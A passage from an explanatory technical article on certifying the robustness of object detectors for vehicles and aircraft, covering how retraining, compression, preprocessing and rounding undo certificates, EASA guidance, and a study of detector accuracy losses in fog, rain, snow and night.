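- **Retraining** produces new weights, so the developer has to compute all certificates again. At 191 seconds per image, the average that Brückner and colleagues report for one of their tests, 1,000 images take 53 hours.
- **Compression** removes weights or stores them with fewer digits. An old certificate survives only if someone proves that the compressed network's output stays close to the original's over the whole perturbation set. For example, if a certificate lets each edge of a correct 100 by 100 pixel box move by at most 10 pixels, and compression moves it by at most another 2, the worst IoU falls from 0.64 to 0.58. The detection is still certified at τ = 0.5 but no longer at τ = 0.6.
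- **Preprocessing** changes what the certified radius means. If new software doubles the contrast before the image reaches the network, a change of one grey level at the camera becomes two at the network. A certificate for two grey levels at the network's input then covers only one at the camera. The clean input is different too, so the old certificate may not apply to it at all.

In its guidance, EASA asks developers to document any compression, assess its effect, and validate every later conversion of the trained network. If an optimisation changes the network's behaviour, the developer has to include it in the verification of the trained network. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation. Such a system would need new certificates after every update.

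### Rounding and deployed code

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. If a verifier proves that a pedestrian's score never falls below 0.251, and rounding in the vehicle lowers the score by 0.002, the score can fall to 0.249, and a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would then discard the box.

Rounding can also make the verifier wrong. Le and Cao cite a benchmark that Manino and colleagues designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were incorrect. They also cite the organisers of the 2025 verification competition, who found that the same query can give different results on different hardware. Jia and Rinard deliberately built networks that exploit rounding errors in verifiers.

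The code in the vehicle may differ from the verified code in other ways, for example in how it resizes images or performs NMS. Some researchers also simplify a network to make the proof easier. Brückner and colleagues, for instance, replaced max pooling with averaging, so their certificates would apply only to a product that also uses averaging.

EASA asks developers to set a tolerance for differences between the outputs of the trained network and the deployed one. If a certificate for the trained network has a margin larger than this tolerance, it would also hold for the deployed network, provided that their outputs differ by no more than the tolerance on every image in the perturbation set. Comparing the outputs on test images supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

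### Fog, rain, snow and night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) studied disturbances far larger than any certified radius. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K driving dataset and tested them on images from the ACDC dataset taken in bad weather or at night. The table gives each detector's mean AP on clear images at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the percentage of that score it lost.

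| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The clear images and the others come from different datasets, so the losses include any effects of different cameras and streets as well as the effect of the weather. A clear-weather test on images from ACDC would have separated the effect of the weather from the rest.

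The losses at night also depend heavily on rare objects. Mahin and colleagues give cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight in the average, but the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m lost 91% of its AP for trucks, 78% for buses, 35% for people and 22% for cars. Its average loss was 54% across all four classes, but 27% for cars and people alone. That is still serious, since the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%.

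Certified radii are tiny compared with changes in natural light. If dusk darkens every colour value in a 640 by 480 image by 50 grey levels, the ℓ2 size of the change is 188, more than 500 times the certified radius of 0.36. Certificates for brightness and contrast cover larger changes than those for noise, but Cohen and colleagues could certify only 38% of their runway images for a contrast change of 3%. Night also brings headlights, deep shadows and more sensor noise, which a single number for brightness or contrast can't describe.

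The fog results show that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Fog alters most of an image by far more than one grey level, yet it barely affected four of the five detectors. The attacks in earlier sections did great damage with changes of about one grey level or less. A larger certified radius therefore doesn't imply that a detector will do better in bad weather.

### What a small radius is worth

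One can argue from this that certified bounds have little to do with road safety. A detector certified on every clear daytime image in the test set might still miss most pedestrians at night. Making a detector easier to certify can also reduce its ordinary accuracy, as the constraint in LipSSD did on everyday photographs. If the same happened with street scenes, the detector would miss more pedestrians every day in return for protection against attacks that may never occur. Collecting more night images might be a better use of the effort.

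Small perturbations expose weaknesses that ordinary tests can easily miss, because those tests contain only the images that somebody happened to record. Cohen and colleagues call stability under plausible disturbances "a minimal requirement" for having some confidence in a system. If the predicted box around a runway becomes useless when the image brightens by half a grey level, the network has a defect that matters in any weather. Elboher and colleagues' verifier found failures of this kind on traffic signs, and random noise of the same size would probably have revealed far fewer.

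This reply is convincing when the verifier produces an image on which the detector fails, because the image shows a real defect and the developer can examine it and add it to the training data. But attacks also find such images, usually with much less computation. When the verifier merely fails to find a proof, as with Cohen and colleagues' distant runways, the reason may be loose bounds rather than a defect in the detector.

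Only a proof can rule out every failure within the radius. This is useful if the radius matches a threat the vehicle will actually face, such as known sensor noise or an attacker with limited access to the image data. Performance in rain and darkness needs other evidence, mainly tests on images recorded in those conditions.
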